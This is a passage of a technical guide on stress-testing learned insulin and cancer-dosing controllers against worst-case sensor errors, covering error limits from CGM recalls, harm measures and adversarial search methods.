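The cap on each reading is the simplest limit and gives the adversary the most freedom, because the error can swing from one extreme to the other within five minutes. The tester must choose whether to express the cap in mg/dL or as a percentage. The limit of 20 mg/dL that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used is a third of the true value at 60 mg/dL but only a tenth at 200 mg/dL. A mixed cap such as $\lvert\delta_t\rvert \le \max(15,\ 0.15h_t)$ follows the regulation more closely, with a fixed allowance at low glucose and a proportional one at higher levels. Both 15s are still percentiles, which some readings can exceed, so the tester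 may want to replace them with larger numbers.

If the test limits how much the sensor error can change between readings, it must also limit the error's total size. An error that grows by 1 mg/dL per reading can reach 288 mg/dL after a day of 288 readings. Even a drift of 0.1 mg/dL per reading adds up to about 29 mg/dL a day, and it can continue for ten days or more on some sensors.

Pressure on the sensor causes difficulty for a strict cap on change, because the reading can jump when the wearer rolls over. One way round this is to allow a small number of exceptions:

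$$\lvert\delta_t\rvert \le \varepsilon \text{ at every step, and } \lvert\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\rvert > \rho \text{ at no more than } k \text{ steps}$$

With $k = 2$, the error can jump once when the wearer lies down on the sensor and once when they get up, but must otherwise change slowly. The adversary can still create a false trend, but no longer every half hour.

Some of these sets are small enough to search almost completely. A constant bias is a single number, so the tester can try values from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ in small steps. Three bad readings in a day, however, can occur at about 3.9 million different combinations of times, and the tester must also choose the size of each error.

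A fixed cap on the size of the error does not suit a stuck signal well. If the reading freezes at 120 mg/dL while glucose falls by 2 mg/dL a minute, the reading is 60 mg/dL too high after half an hour, and the error keeps growing. The error also depends on the controller, because any insulin it gives in response to the frozen reading makes glucose fall further. The tester should therefore limit how long the signal can stay stuck and use the simulator to calculate the error.

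A missing signal has no error to limit, so the test covers what the controller does without data. It might repeat the last dose, return to a preset background rate or stop. The simulation should include that fallback even if an ordinary program handles it rather than the learned part. The regulation bars gaps long enough to prevent a connected device from doing its job, but it doesn't give a limit in minutes. Long gaps do occur. The French diabetes association, Fédération des Diabétiques, passed on a warning from the manufacturer Abbott that two of its apps lost the sensor's signal on and off for prolonged periods on phones running Android 13. Users received no alarms for high or low glucose, and those with the FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor received no readings either.

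The tester must decide separately how to handle lag. A CGM can be as much as 15 minutes behind a finger-prick meter, according to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, that delay alone makes the reading 30 mg/dL too high. Some simulators already include the time glucose takes to pass from the blood into the fluid under the skin, so the lag is part of $h_t$. But the accuracy studies compare the CGM with blood, so their errors also include the lag. A tester who applies limits from those studies in such a simulator will count the lag twice.

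Testing each type of sensor fault separately is usually better than combining them all in one large set. If the controller fails under a constant bias, the engineer knows to look at calibration. If it fails when every fault is allowed at once, the cause could be any combination of faults, including many that will never occur together. Combinations are still worth testing, starting with pairs of faults that share a cause, such as a sensor losing its signal and then reading low when it reconnects.

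### What recalls add

Recall notices show what happens when sensors don't work as designed, which accuracy studies don't test. In 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because a small number might read too high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* warns of severe hypoglycaemia and records two injuries and no deaths. California's public health department, CDPH, gives the number of sensors as 8,174 and says one way they could cause harm is by leading to the delivery of too much insulin.

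A much larger recall followed in November 2025 for the opposite fault. It covered about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, some of which read too low. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths that Abbott had associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. According to WTOP News, there were 736 injuries at the time of the recall. The FDA warns that people may respond to the false readings by eating too much carbohydrate, or by skipping or delaying insulin. A closed loop could make a similar mistake by itself, and the French medicines agency, ANSM, notes that the recalled models also worked with CamAPS FX, an app that runs a hybrid closed loop.

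The two recalls had similar injury rates, with about one reported injury per 4,100 sensors in the first and one serious injury per 3,500 in the second. Two reports are far too few for a reliable comparison, and many injuries may go unreported. Still, the figures give no reason to treat false low readings as harmless. An error set that only lets the sensor read high, or a harm measure that counts only hypoglycaemia, would leave out the fault associated with seven deaths.

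Recalls also show that one device can fail in several ways. In November 2026, Abbott recalled a batch of FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus sensors in France because their readings could be incorrect, delayed or missing. Vidal's *Capteurs FREESTYLE LIBRE 2 PLUS* says that the recall covered a few hundred sensors and that Abbott had received no reports of harm by 6 November.

None of these notices gives the size of the errors in mg/dL. A tester can use them to choose which failures to include, but needs other sources to set the limits on error size and duration.

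### Error models

One such source is a statistical model of how CGM errors develop. Breton and Kovatchev published an early one in 2008, and SimGlucose uses a version of it that works in 15-minute steps:

$$e_n = 0.7\,(e_{n-1} + v_n)$$

Here $v_n$ is a new random number from a standard bell curve, and a second formula converts $e_n$ into an error in mg/dL. In this model, 70% of an error remains after 15 minutes and about 24% after an hour. The model therefore includes some of the persistence that independent random errors lack.

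Testers normally draw the $v_n$ at random, but an adversary can choose them instead, subject to a limit such as $\lvert v_n\rvert \le 2$. Every error sequence then changes over time roughly as real errors do, according to the model. But the limit is looser than it looks, because an adversary that always chooses $v_n = 2$ pushes $e_n$ towards $0.7 \times 2 / 0.3 \approx 4.7$, while the standard deviation of $e_n$ under the model is only about 1.

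A second limit, on the sum of all the $v_n^2$, restricts how long the error can stay large. Over an eight-hour night of 32 steps, the model produces a sum above 46 only 5% of the time. If the tester sets the limit at 46, the adversary can use at most eleven values of 2, which last less than three hours. This kind of model describes working sensors, so a faulty batch needs a separate test. Its accuracy also depends on the recordings used to build it.

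### A blood test with different limits

Other sensors need different limits. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood that doctors use to track prostate cancer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained a controller that decides each month whether a simulated patient should take the drug abiraterone. It receives the logarithm of PSA relative to its level before treatment. If $B_t$ is the amount of tumour at visit $t$, the reading is

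$$y_t = \log(B_t / B_0) + \delta_t, \qquad \lvert\delta_t\rvert \le 0.2$$

An error of 0.2 on this scale makes PSA look 22% too high or 18% too low. Xie and colleagues drew the errors at random within the cap rather than letting an adversary choose them. They justified the size of the cap by comparing it with a published figure of about 19%. A change between two consecutive PSA measurements must be at least that large for doctors to distinguish it from laboratory error and the patient's normal variation.

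The comparison is looser than it seems because the 19% refers to the difference between two measurements, while the cap applies to each one. If one reading is 0.2 too low and the next is 0.2 too high, PSA appears to rise by 49% in a patient whose tumour has not changed. Even with random errors, about a third of successive pairs would differ by more than 19%, whereas laboratories usually set such thresholds so that normal variation exceeds them about one time in twenty. A tester who wants to stop error alone from producing a change of more than 19% would need to cap the error in each reading at about 9%.

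The wider cap may still be justified, because PSA is an indirect measure. Xie and colleagues point out that scans can show a tumour progressing while PSA does not rise. If $\delta_t$ has to cover that mismatch as well as laboratory error, 0.2 may be too small. The tester should say which of these errors the limit covers.

### Testing a range of limits

Since the evidence rarely settles on a single number, the tester should run the search at several limits and plot the worst-case harm against them:

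$$H^*(\varepsilon) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta_\varepsilon} H(\delta)$$

where $\Delta_\varepsilon$ is the error set with limit $\varepsilon$. For the toy controller, which brought its patient to 56 mg/dL when readings could be 15% wrong, the lowest final glucose is $110 - 360\varepsilon$. That crosses 70 at an error of 11.1% and 54 at 15.6%. A test at 15% alone would find that the patient stays above the lower hypoglycaemia threshold, and a test at 16% would find the reverse. On a curve, the reader can see that 15% is close to the edge.

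Curves can also bend sharply where an error becomes large enough to defeat a safety rule. In the prostate simulation, a tumour counts as having progressed once it is 20% above its starting size, and a rule restarts the drug whenever the PSA reading returns to its starting level. On the log scale, 20% is 0.182, so a reading can make a tumour that has grown by 20% look smaller than it was at the start only if the cap is above 0.182. With a cap of 0.2, this can happen, and the restart may then come too late. A tester who stopped at a cap of 0.15 would not learn that this rule can fail.

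For a CGM, sensible points on the horizontal axis include the 15%, 20% and 40% bands from the accuracy rules, followed by larger values to represent faulty sensors. The curve also helps check the search. Any error sequence allowed at 15% is also allowed at 20%, so the true worst case can't be less harmful at 20%. If the search finds less harm at 20% than at 15%, it has failed to find the worst case at 20%.

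### Scoring the patient instead of the reading

The harm measure has to use the true state $s_t$. Trials in people usually calculate time in range from the CGM readings, and it is easy to reuse that calculation in a simulation. Suppose the sensor reads 60 too high and the controller has brought true glucose down to 60. The sensor then reads 120, and time in range calculated from the readings is perfect. A sensor stuck at 120 would also give 100% time in range, whatever the patient's true glucose.

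Scoring the reading also allows the adversary to make the test record harm that hasn't occurred. It can make the sensor report 40 when true glucose is 120, and the test will record severe hypoglycaemia in a patient who is fine. The search would then favour errors that produce alarming readings rather than errors that lead the controller to harm the patient. Xie and colleagues avoid both problems by defining progression by the state of the simulated tumour, even though the controller receives only PSA.

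### Glucose measures that disagree

A score based on true glucose can still reduce a day to one number in several ways, and these can give very different results, as three simplified eight-hour nights show. In each, glucose stays at 120 except during a single bad spell.

| | Night A: 52 mg/dL for 2 hours | Night B: 38 mg/dL for 15 minutes | Night C: 300 mg/dL for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes below 54 | 120 | 15 | 0 |
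| Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | 52 | 38 | 120 |
| Average risk index | 5.2 | 1.4 | 25.5 |

Night A is the worst by time below 54, night B by lowest glucose, and night C by the risk index. An adversary would therefore look for quite different errors depending on which measure the tester chose.

Time below 54 mg/dL is familiar to clinicians and accounts for duration, but it counts a minute at 53 the same as a minute at 30. It is also zero for every night that stays above 54, so it cannot guide a search from those nights toward ones with dangerous lows. The lowest glucose can, but it ignores how long the low lasts. Neither measure registers night C, which a sensor that reads too low might cause if the controller responded by withholding insulin.

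The risk index in the table is one that Kovatchev and colleagues designed so that low and high glucose would count on a common scale:

$$r(g) = 10\left[1.509\left((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2$$

The risk value is close to zero at a glucose level of 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, to about 20 at 52, 40 at 38 and 34 at 300. Averaging it over the night gives an index that accounts for both depth and duration, but six hours of high glucose then outweighs 15 minutes of dangerously low glucose. Researchers therefore often split the index into a low part and a high part. The low part is 5.1 for night A, 1.3 for night B and zero for night C, so it still rates the long, mild low as worse than the short, deep one.

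The training reward is the easiest measure to use because the program already calculates it. It is also the measure most likely to miss the controller's failures, because the controller was trained to score well on it. If the reward leaves out a kind of harm, training did not teach the controller to avoid that harm, and a test that uses the same reward cannot detect it. The reward may also contain terms that exist only to make training work, like the penalty that Fox and colleagues set for extreme glucose values. An adversary minimising such a reward would push glucose towards those extremes, where the simulator is least believable.

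Clinicians have to judge which of the three nights is the worst, because no formula can determine it. The safest course is to report low and high glucose separately, measuring for each how far glucose went out of range and how long it stayed there.

### A margin to a safety requirement

Another approach starts from a rule that the patient's glucose must obey and measures how far it is from breaking that rule. Signal temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules about quantities that change over time. For example, "glucose must not stay below 70 for more than half an hour" becomes, for an eight-hour night,

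$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,450]}\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\ (g \ge 70)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", with the times in minutes. So from every moment in the first 450 minutes, glucose must be at 70 or above at some point in the next 30. To obtain a margin, we replace "always" with a minimum and "at some point" with a maximum:

$$\text{margin} = \min_{0 \le t \le 450}\ \ \max_{t \le t' \le t+30}\ (g_{t'} - 70)$$

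The margin is positive if the patient's glucose satisfied the rule and negative if it did not. On night A, glucose stays at or below 52 for some half-hours, so the inner maximum falls to −18 mg/dL, which becomes the margin. On night B, the low lasts only 15 minutes, so every half-hour includes some time at 120 and the margin is +50 mg/dL.

Night B therefore passes, although glucose fell to 38. The calculation is correct, but the rule limits only how long a low lasts, not how deep it goes. A second rule, that glucose must never fall below 54, gives margins of −2 for night A and −16 for night B. If both rules must be met, the overall margin is the lower of the two, which is −18 for night A and −16 for night B.

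The two nights now have nearly the same score, and the tester can see which rule each one broke. A third rule, that glucose must not stay above 250 for more than two hours, would give night C a margin of −50. That doesn't make night C three times as bad as the others, since a 10 mg/dL difference matters far more at 50 than at 300. Before comparing margins across rules, the tester should divide each margin by a set amount for its rule, chosen so that clinicians consider those amounts equally serious.

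The negative of the margin can then serve as $H$. Unlike a simple pass or fail, it distinguishes a night that only just stayed within the rules from one that stayed well within them throughout, which helps the search.

### Harm compared with standard care

All of these measures judge an outcome on its own. The harm rate instead compares each patient's outcome $Y_i$, where higher is better, with the same patient's outcome under standard care:

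$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,Y_i^{\text{controller}} < Y_i^{\text{standard}} - m\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if patient $i$ does worse by more than the margin $m$, and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues use a margin of three months without progression because patients in the trial their simulator is based on had scans every 12 weeks, so a smaller difference might not have shown up.

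*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives a small example of why the measure of harm matters. Four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two points in time. A controller that maximised the total outcome would choose surgery at both points, which gives a total of 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Using surgery first and medication second reduces the total to 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

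Nobody can observe a real patient's outcomes under both treatments. Li and colleagues therefore assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, and they recommend trying several values because nobody can estimate the right one from the data. Suppose one treatment is better by 5 points on average and outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 10. Their formula for bell-shaped outcomes gives a harm rate of 36% if the two outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if the correlation is 0.9. Testers using a simulator don't need this assumption because they can treat the same virtual patient both ways.

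The tester still has to decide what sensor standard care should have. People who dose their own insulin often use a CGM too, and the injuries in the recalls show that a faulty one can seriously harm them. If the controller and standard care get the same faulty sensor, the harm rate shows whether the controller handles the fault worse than a person would. If standard care gets accurate readings, the harm rate also includes the harm caused by the fault itself. The first comparison is fairer to the controller, but the second is closer to the harm a patient suffers when a sensor goes wrong.

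A harm rate measures how many patients are worse off but not by how much, so a patient who loses four months counts the same as one who loses forty. Li and colleagues therefore also define a harm value, the average size of the losses. For insulin, the tester should also report the worst individual loss, because a single episode of severe low blood sugar can kill.

### An endpoint that rewarded withholding treatment

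A poorly chosen outcome can make a test worthless even when every calculation is correct, as the prostate cancer simulation shows. The simulated treatment is adaptive therapy, which pauses the drug after the tumour responds. During the break, cancer cells that are still sensitive to the drug recover and compete with the resistant ones, which can delay resistance. The controller sets the length of each break.

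Xie and colleagues count the tumour as having progressed once it is 20% larger than at the start, whether or not the patient is taking the drug at the time. In an appendix, they try another definition from earlier work on a different prostate cancer treatment. Under that definition, the tumour has progressed only if it is above the threshold and still growing during treatment. This makes some clinical sense, since a tumour that shrinks when the drug resumes is still treatable.

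But growth during a break is then not penalized. They compared the learned controller with a rule that withholds the drug whenever the simulation permits, treating only at the first visit and when PSA has returned to its starting level. The rule and all three training runs of the controller averaged 53.79 months without progression. AT50, an existing rule that pauses the drug when PSA halves and resumes it at the starting level, averaged 29.58 months under the first definition and 52.60 under the second. This increase came entirely from the change in definition, since patients received the same treatment in both cases.

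A worst-case test with that endpoint could miss the errors it is meant to find. If the sensor reads too low during a break in treatment, the drug restarts late and the tumour has longer to grow, but that growth would count only if it continued after treatment resumed. The controller could therefore appear robust to errors that let the tumour grow.

This kind of mistake is easy to detect. Before testing the learned controller, the tester can score a few crude ones, such as a pump that gives no insulin, a pump that gives a fixed dose all day, or a rule that withholds a cancer drug whenever possible. If one of them scores as well as the learned controller, either the task is trivial or the measure is wrong.

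### Signs of a bad choice

The tester can check the error limits in a similar way, by counting how many whole sequences of errors recorded from real sensors fall inside $\Delta$. If hardly any do, a controller that passes the test hasn't been shown to work with real sensors. A cap of 15% on every reading would probably fail this check, because the accuracy rules allow many readings outside it.

Another warning sign is a test that no controller fails. The controllers may be good, or the error limits may be so tight that the adversary can barely change the sensor readings. To find out which, the tester can run the same test on a controller with a known fault, such as one that ignores insulin already delivered but yet to take effect. If that controller also passes, the limits are too tight. It is also worth widening the limits until the learned controller fails, because a first failure at 60%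 error is much stronger evidence of robustness than a pass in a test that stopped at 10%.

Averages need particular care because opposite harms can cancel out. A patient who spends half the day at 60 mg/dL and the other half at 180 has an average of 120, which looks ideal. An average across patients can also hide harm to some of them. With accurate PSA readings and the stricter definition of progression, AT50 nearly doubled the average time without progression, from 15.81 months under continuous treatment to 29.58. Yet 28.4% of the virtual patients progressed more than three months sooner on AT50 than under continuous treatment. This happened to 39.9% of the third of patients who began with the smallest share of resistant cells, compared with 10.8% of the third with the largest share.

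## Searching for the worst error sequence

Once the tester has chosen an error set $\Delta$ and a harm measure $H$, finding the worst-case harm $H^*$ is an optimisation problem. The tester fixes the controller, one virtual patient and one day of meals, then varies only the errors, looking for the permitted sequence $\delta$ with the largest $H(\delta)$. The tester must choose 288 errors for a day of CGM data, and each attempt requires simulating the controller and patient through the whole treatment. The overnight tests by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took about 36 seconds each, so 1,500 attempts at that speed would take 15 hours.

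### Why the worst error now can be the wrong choice

The shortcut of picking the most harmful error at each reading in turn fails even on the toy controller. Each new reading joins the recent group, where an extra 18 mg/dL raises the forecast by 6, so an adversary maximizing the immediate dose makes every reading 18 too high. After twelve such readings, the controller gives 0.70 units and the patient ends at 92 mg/dL.

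The worst sequence takes the patient to 56, and its first six readings are 18 too low. Each of those readings reduces the dose calculated at that moment, so the reading-by-reading adversary never chooses a low reading. They cause harm only half an hour later, once they have moved into the older group.

Limits on the errors are another reason for the adversary to plan ahead. If the test permits three bad readings a night, an adversary that uses them all before midnight has none left for the hour after a large correction dose later that night, when they might do more harm.

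### The adversary's own decision problem

Reinforcement learning deals with this kind of planning, and here the adversary can be the learner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out the theory for controllers in general. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. They then add an adversary that can change what the controller receives but not the true state, and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

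If the controller is fixed, the lowest total reward that the adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

$B(s)$ is the set of false states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. The controller chooses its action $a$ based on the false state $\hat{s}$, but the patient moves from the true state $s$ to $s'$. $R$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. To solve the equation, a program can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the error in $V$ shrinks at least tenfold after 22 rounds.

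The equation has the same form as an ordinary learner's. For the adversary, the controller is part of the environment, the action is the false reading, and the reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Any method for training a controller therefore also works for the adversary.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a target and several traps. The controller follows the best possible rule for accurate readings and, given such readings, always reaches the target. If the adversary can report any neighbouring square instead of the true one, it can repeatedly steer the controller into a trap. The example uses no neural network, so the weakness lies in the rule itself.

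The theory assumes that the controller acts only on the current reading of the state. Insulin controllers also remember past readings and doses. The remedy is to count that memory as part of the state. Let $x_t = (s_t, m_t, b_t)$, where $m_t$ is everything the controller remembers and $b_t$ is whatever the error limits depend on, such as the previous error or the number of bad readings left. The most harm still to come is then

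$$W_t(x_t) = \max_{\delta_t}\left[\,r(x_t, \delta_t) + W_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the harm added at this step and the adversary may change only the newest reading. If the harm measure is the lowest glucose of the night, which is not a sum over steps, $x_t$ must also include the lowest value so far.

Every practical method avoids building a full table of $W$, which a program could in principle fill in by working back from the last step. The network of Fox and colleagues takes 96 numbers as input, and the simulator's 13 differential equations add at least 13 more. Even if each number could take only ten values, the table would need at least $10^{109}$ entries.

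### Random sampling

The simplest method draws sequences from the error set, simulates each, and keeps the worst. It requires one simulation per draw and no access to the controller's weights. Its results depend heavily on how the tester draws the errors.

For the toy controller, independent errors spread evenly between −18 and +18 bring glucose below 70 about once in 1.2 million decisions. If the tester instead makes each error either −18 or +18, 28 of the 4,096 possible patterns bring it below 70, or about 1 in 146. The second method doesn't model ordinary sensor noise, but it is a much better search because this controller's worst cases lie at the limits.

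Random sampling can work well in other fields. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) reports tests on 21 safety requirements from a 2025 competition for falsification tools, covering systems such as a car's automatic gearbox and a fighter jet. Each tool had ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. Uniform random sampling found violations of 12 requirements in all ten runs. For one of these, in a car-following model, it needed 28.5 simulations on average, while the best specialised tool in the competition needed 31.4.

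Random sampling found no violation in any run on six other requirements. One of these is that a car must stay at or below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds. The car reaches 120.2 if the throttle is held fully open throughout, but only 119.6 if the throttle is closed after the third of seven control points. Random draws almost never hold several controls at their limits at once, which is also why they miss the toy controller's worst pattern.

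### Following the slope of one dose

For most neural networks, a program can calculate how a small change in an input would change the output. The fast gradient sign method uses that slope to choose an error in one step:

$$\delta_t = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial o_t}\right)$$

The error is $+\varepsilon$ if a higher reading would raise the dose and $-\varepsilon$ if it would lower the dose. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recalculates the slope after each, and moves the error back inside the limit if a step goes outside. Both methods need the controller's weights. They add one or a few dozen passes through the network per reading, which takes little computation because neither method reruns the simulation.

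Researchers developed these methods for images, where thousands of pixels can change at once. With a single glucose reading per step, a tester could just as well try every whole-number error from −18 to +18 and keep the one that gives the largest dose. That would also avoid flat spots, where the slope is zero and these methods have no direction to follow. For example, if true glucose is 100, the toy controller forecasts 100 and gives no insulin. Raising the newest reading by the full 15% lifts the forecast to 105, still below the target of 110, so the dose stays at zero. Yet if all twelve readings were 15% high, the controller would give a dose.

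The bigger problem is that the error causing the largest dose now may not cause the most harm later. One variant searches for the error that changes the action most in any direction, but it has the same weakness. Another picks the error with the lowest estimated future reward, using a network left over from training to make the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that such leftover estimates can be poor guides. They trained a new estimate for the finished controller, with a penalty to stop tiny changes in the action from causing large swings in the estimate. On a simulated one-legged robot that scored 3,168 without errors, errors chosen using the leftover estimate cut the score to 1,799, and those chosen using the new estimate cut it to 779. But an estimate learned from normal operation is based on later readings being accurate, so it cannot be used to plan a low reading now that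 sets up a high one in half an hour.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise object that gradient methods borrowed from image recognition treat each moment as independent. They also show that it matters which inputs contain the errors. A four-wheeled robot still reached its goal when they spread the errors evenly over all its inputs. When they concentrated the same total error on the inputs covering the space in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached its goal.

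### Following the slope of the whole treatment

A better use of gradients is to differentiate the harm itself, through every dose and every change in the patient. Let $F$ be one full turn of the loop, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, \delta_t)$. The program runs the day forwards and stores each step. It then works backwards with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_t} + \lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\delta_t} = \lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta_t}$$

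Here $\partial H/\partial x_t$ is the direct effect of step $t$ on the harm measure, and $\lambda_t$ also includes its effect through all later steps. One forward and one backward run give the slope for all 288 errors, whereas changing each error slightly in turn would take 289 simulations. The program then moves every error a little in the harmful direction, brings the sequence back inside $\Delta$, and repeats.

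For the toy controller, raising a recent reading by 1 mg/dL lowers the final glucose by a third of a mg/dL, while raising an older reading by the same amount increases it by a sixth. The program follows these slopes by lowering older readings and raising recent ones, and it reaches the pattern that ends at 56 mg/dL in a single full-sized step.

The tester needs the controller's weights and a differentiable simulator, and many simulators are not differentiable. Even with both, the search can stall where the slope is zero, which happens wherever the pump is off or a harm measure such as time below 54 mg/dL is stuck at zero. Because insulin acts for up to six hours, the calculation also multiplies the effects of about 72 steps, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The method climbs only to the nearest peak, so it needs many different starting sequences.

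When the simulator has no usable gradients, the tester can train a substitute that does. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate a system with random inputs and train a neural network to predict its state at any given time. They run gradient methods on the network and try each failure they find in the original simulator. If the simulator does not reproduce the failure, they exclude it and search again. Building the network takes a lot of computing, so they also offer a version based on a decision tree, which takes less. Both substitutes are trained on random runs, which seldom include dangerous states, so they are likely to be least accurate in the states the search is meant to find.

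### Training an adversary

A trained adversary is a second neural network that chooses the errors during the simulation. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, this network receives the true state and proposes an error, which the program clips to the permitted limit. The controller acts on the false reading, the simulator moves on one step, and the adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward. After each batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adversary.

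The method needs no access to the controller's weights, and it can learn to do slightly less harm now in order to do more later. On a simulated four-legged robot that scored 5,687 without errors, the best earlier method lowered the score to 268. The trained adversary lowered it to −872 by making the robot run in the wrong direction.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods, including two kinds of trained adversary (SA-RL and PA-AD), on four simulated robots. A lower score means more harm.

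| Robot | No errors | Random errors | Largest change in action | New reward estimate | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Each trained adversary did the most harm to two of the four robots, so no single method would have found the worst result for all of them. On Hopper, one of the adversaries did less harm than the simpler method based on a new reward estimate.

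Training an adversary takes many simulations and can fail for the same reasons that training a controller can. The result also depends on settings such as the learning rate. The figure for each controller in the 2021 experiments is therefore the worst result from hundreds of adversaries.

An adversary trained on many patients and days learns errors that do harm on average, so it may miss a sequence that is disastrous for one patient after a particular meal. A search over the errors of a single fixed day can find that sequence because it can use events later in the day to choose earlier errors.

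A trained adversary needs a reward that keeps it within the rules. Qin and colleagues rank the rules by importance and give the reward only at the end of the run. If the adversary has kept every rule, its reward is the margin by which the tested system broke its safety requirement. Otherwise, it receives a fixed penalty for the most important rule it broke and for every rule ranked below it, so it cannot gain by breaking an important rule to satisfy a minor one.

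Qin and colleagues suggest running their trained adversary as a quick check after each small change to the controller's software. A stored error sequence may have no effect on a new version that doses slightly differently, but the adversary reacts to what the new version does. Any failure it causes is real, but if it causes none, the tester still has to train a new adversary, because the old one learned the weaknesses of the old controller.

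### Black-box falsification

Falsification tools usually treat the controller and simulator as one black box. They input an error sequence and get back one number, typically the margin by which the run satisfies or violates a temporal-logic rule. This suits controllers that mix a neural network with hand-written rules, but the tools work poorly when the sequence contains hundreds of separate errors. Testers therefore specify the sequence at a few control points and fill in the values between them. In the gearbox example, seven throttle values and three brake values describe 50 seconds of driving.

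This simplification can exclude the worst case. If a tester sets the CGM error at 13 points two hours apart and joins them with a smooth curve, no choice of values can produce the toy controller's worst pattern, which switches from low to high from one reading to the next.

Evolutionary methods start with a set of random sequences, simulate them all, and keep the most harmful. They then combine and slightly change these to make new sequences, and repeat the process for many rounds. They work well even when small changes to a sequence have no effect on the harm or change it abruptly, but they often need thousands of simulations and can end up with many versions of the same failure.

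Bayesian optimisation is designed to use fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the harm from each untried sequence and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It next simulates a sequence whose predicted harm is either high or very uncertain. The calculations become very slow after about a thousand simulations, and the method scales badly with the number of values to choose.

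*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling on 20 simulated controllers. Bayesian optimisation found failures at a higher rate on all of them. The rate rose from 0.03% with random sampling to 8.72% with Bayesian optimisation for a pendulum, but only from 1.71% to 1.97% for one version of the Hopper robot. These tests slightly changed the system's actual state rather than its sensor readings, so they are evidence about the search method and not about sensor errors.

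FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition, builds a simplified linear model from a few simulations and calculates the worst input for that model. It had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements, and on 15 of those it needed fewer than ten simulations on average.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak replaced the optimiser with a large language model. After each simulation, the model receives the names of the inputs, the safety rule, the recent results and the moment when the system came closest to breaking the rule, then proposes the next input. They report that the model did at least as well as every competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six, its first attempt succeeded in every run. This is possible because the model can infer from the word "throttle" what makes a car go faster. The benchmarks are public, so they may also have been in its training data.

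The language model failed in every run on four other requirements. On a fifth, involving a neural network controller, it succeeded in one run out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. The language model was limited to 100 simulations per run to save money, but random sampling had needed only about 39 on average. The comparison also left out a pacemaker, the competition's one medical system, because its code was missing from the public repository used. A language model could be a cheap source of first guesses for an insulin controller, but there is no good reason yet to rely on it alone.

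### The smallest error that reaches an unsafe state

Instead of fixing the error limit and looking for the most harm, a tester can fix the harm and look for the smallest error that causes it:

$$\varepsilon^* = \min\{\varepsilon : \text{some } \delta \in \Delta_\varepsilon \text{ leads to an unsafe state}\}$$

For the toy controller and a threshold of 70 mg/dL, the answer is 11.1%. The result is easy to compare with a sensor's known accuracy, and for some controllers a program can calculate it with a guarantee.

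Researchers have built such a search for neural controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as a few turn commands. The search grows a tree in which each point is a state of the system and each branch is an action. For every branch, a verification tool calculates the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose that action. An action the network would choose anyway needs no error. The error needed for a path is the largest error needed at any step along it, and the program always extends the path that needs the least.

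The first path the program finds between a safe state and an unsafe one therefore has the smallest possible noise, because the program has already explored every path with less. The search can run forwards from a safe state or backwards from an unsafe one. Searching backwards works well when there are few ways to fail and many ways to begin. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the program started from a collision and worked back to a point where the network would have output "no conflict" twice in a row.

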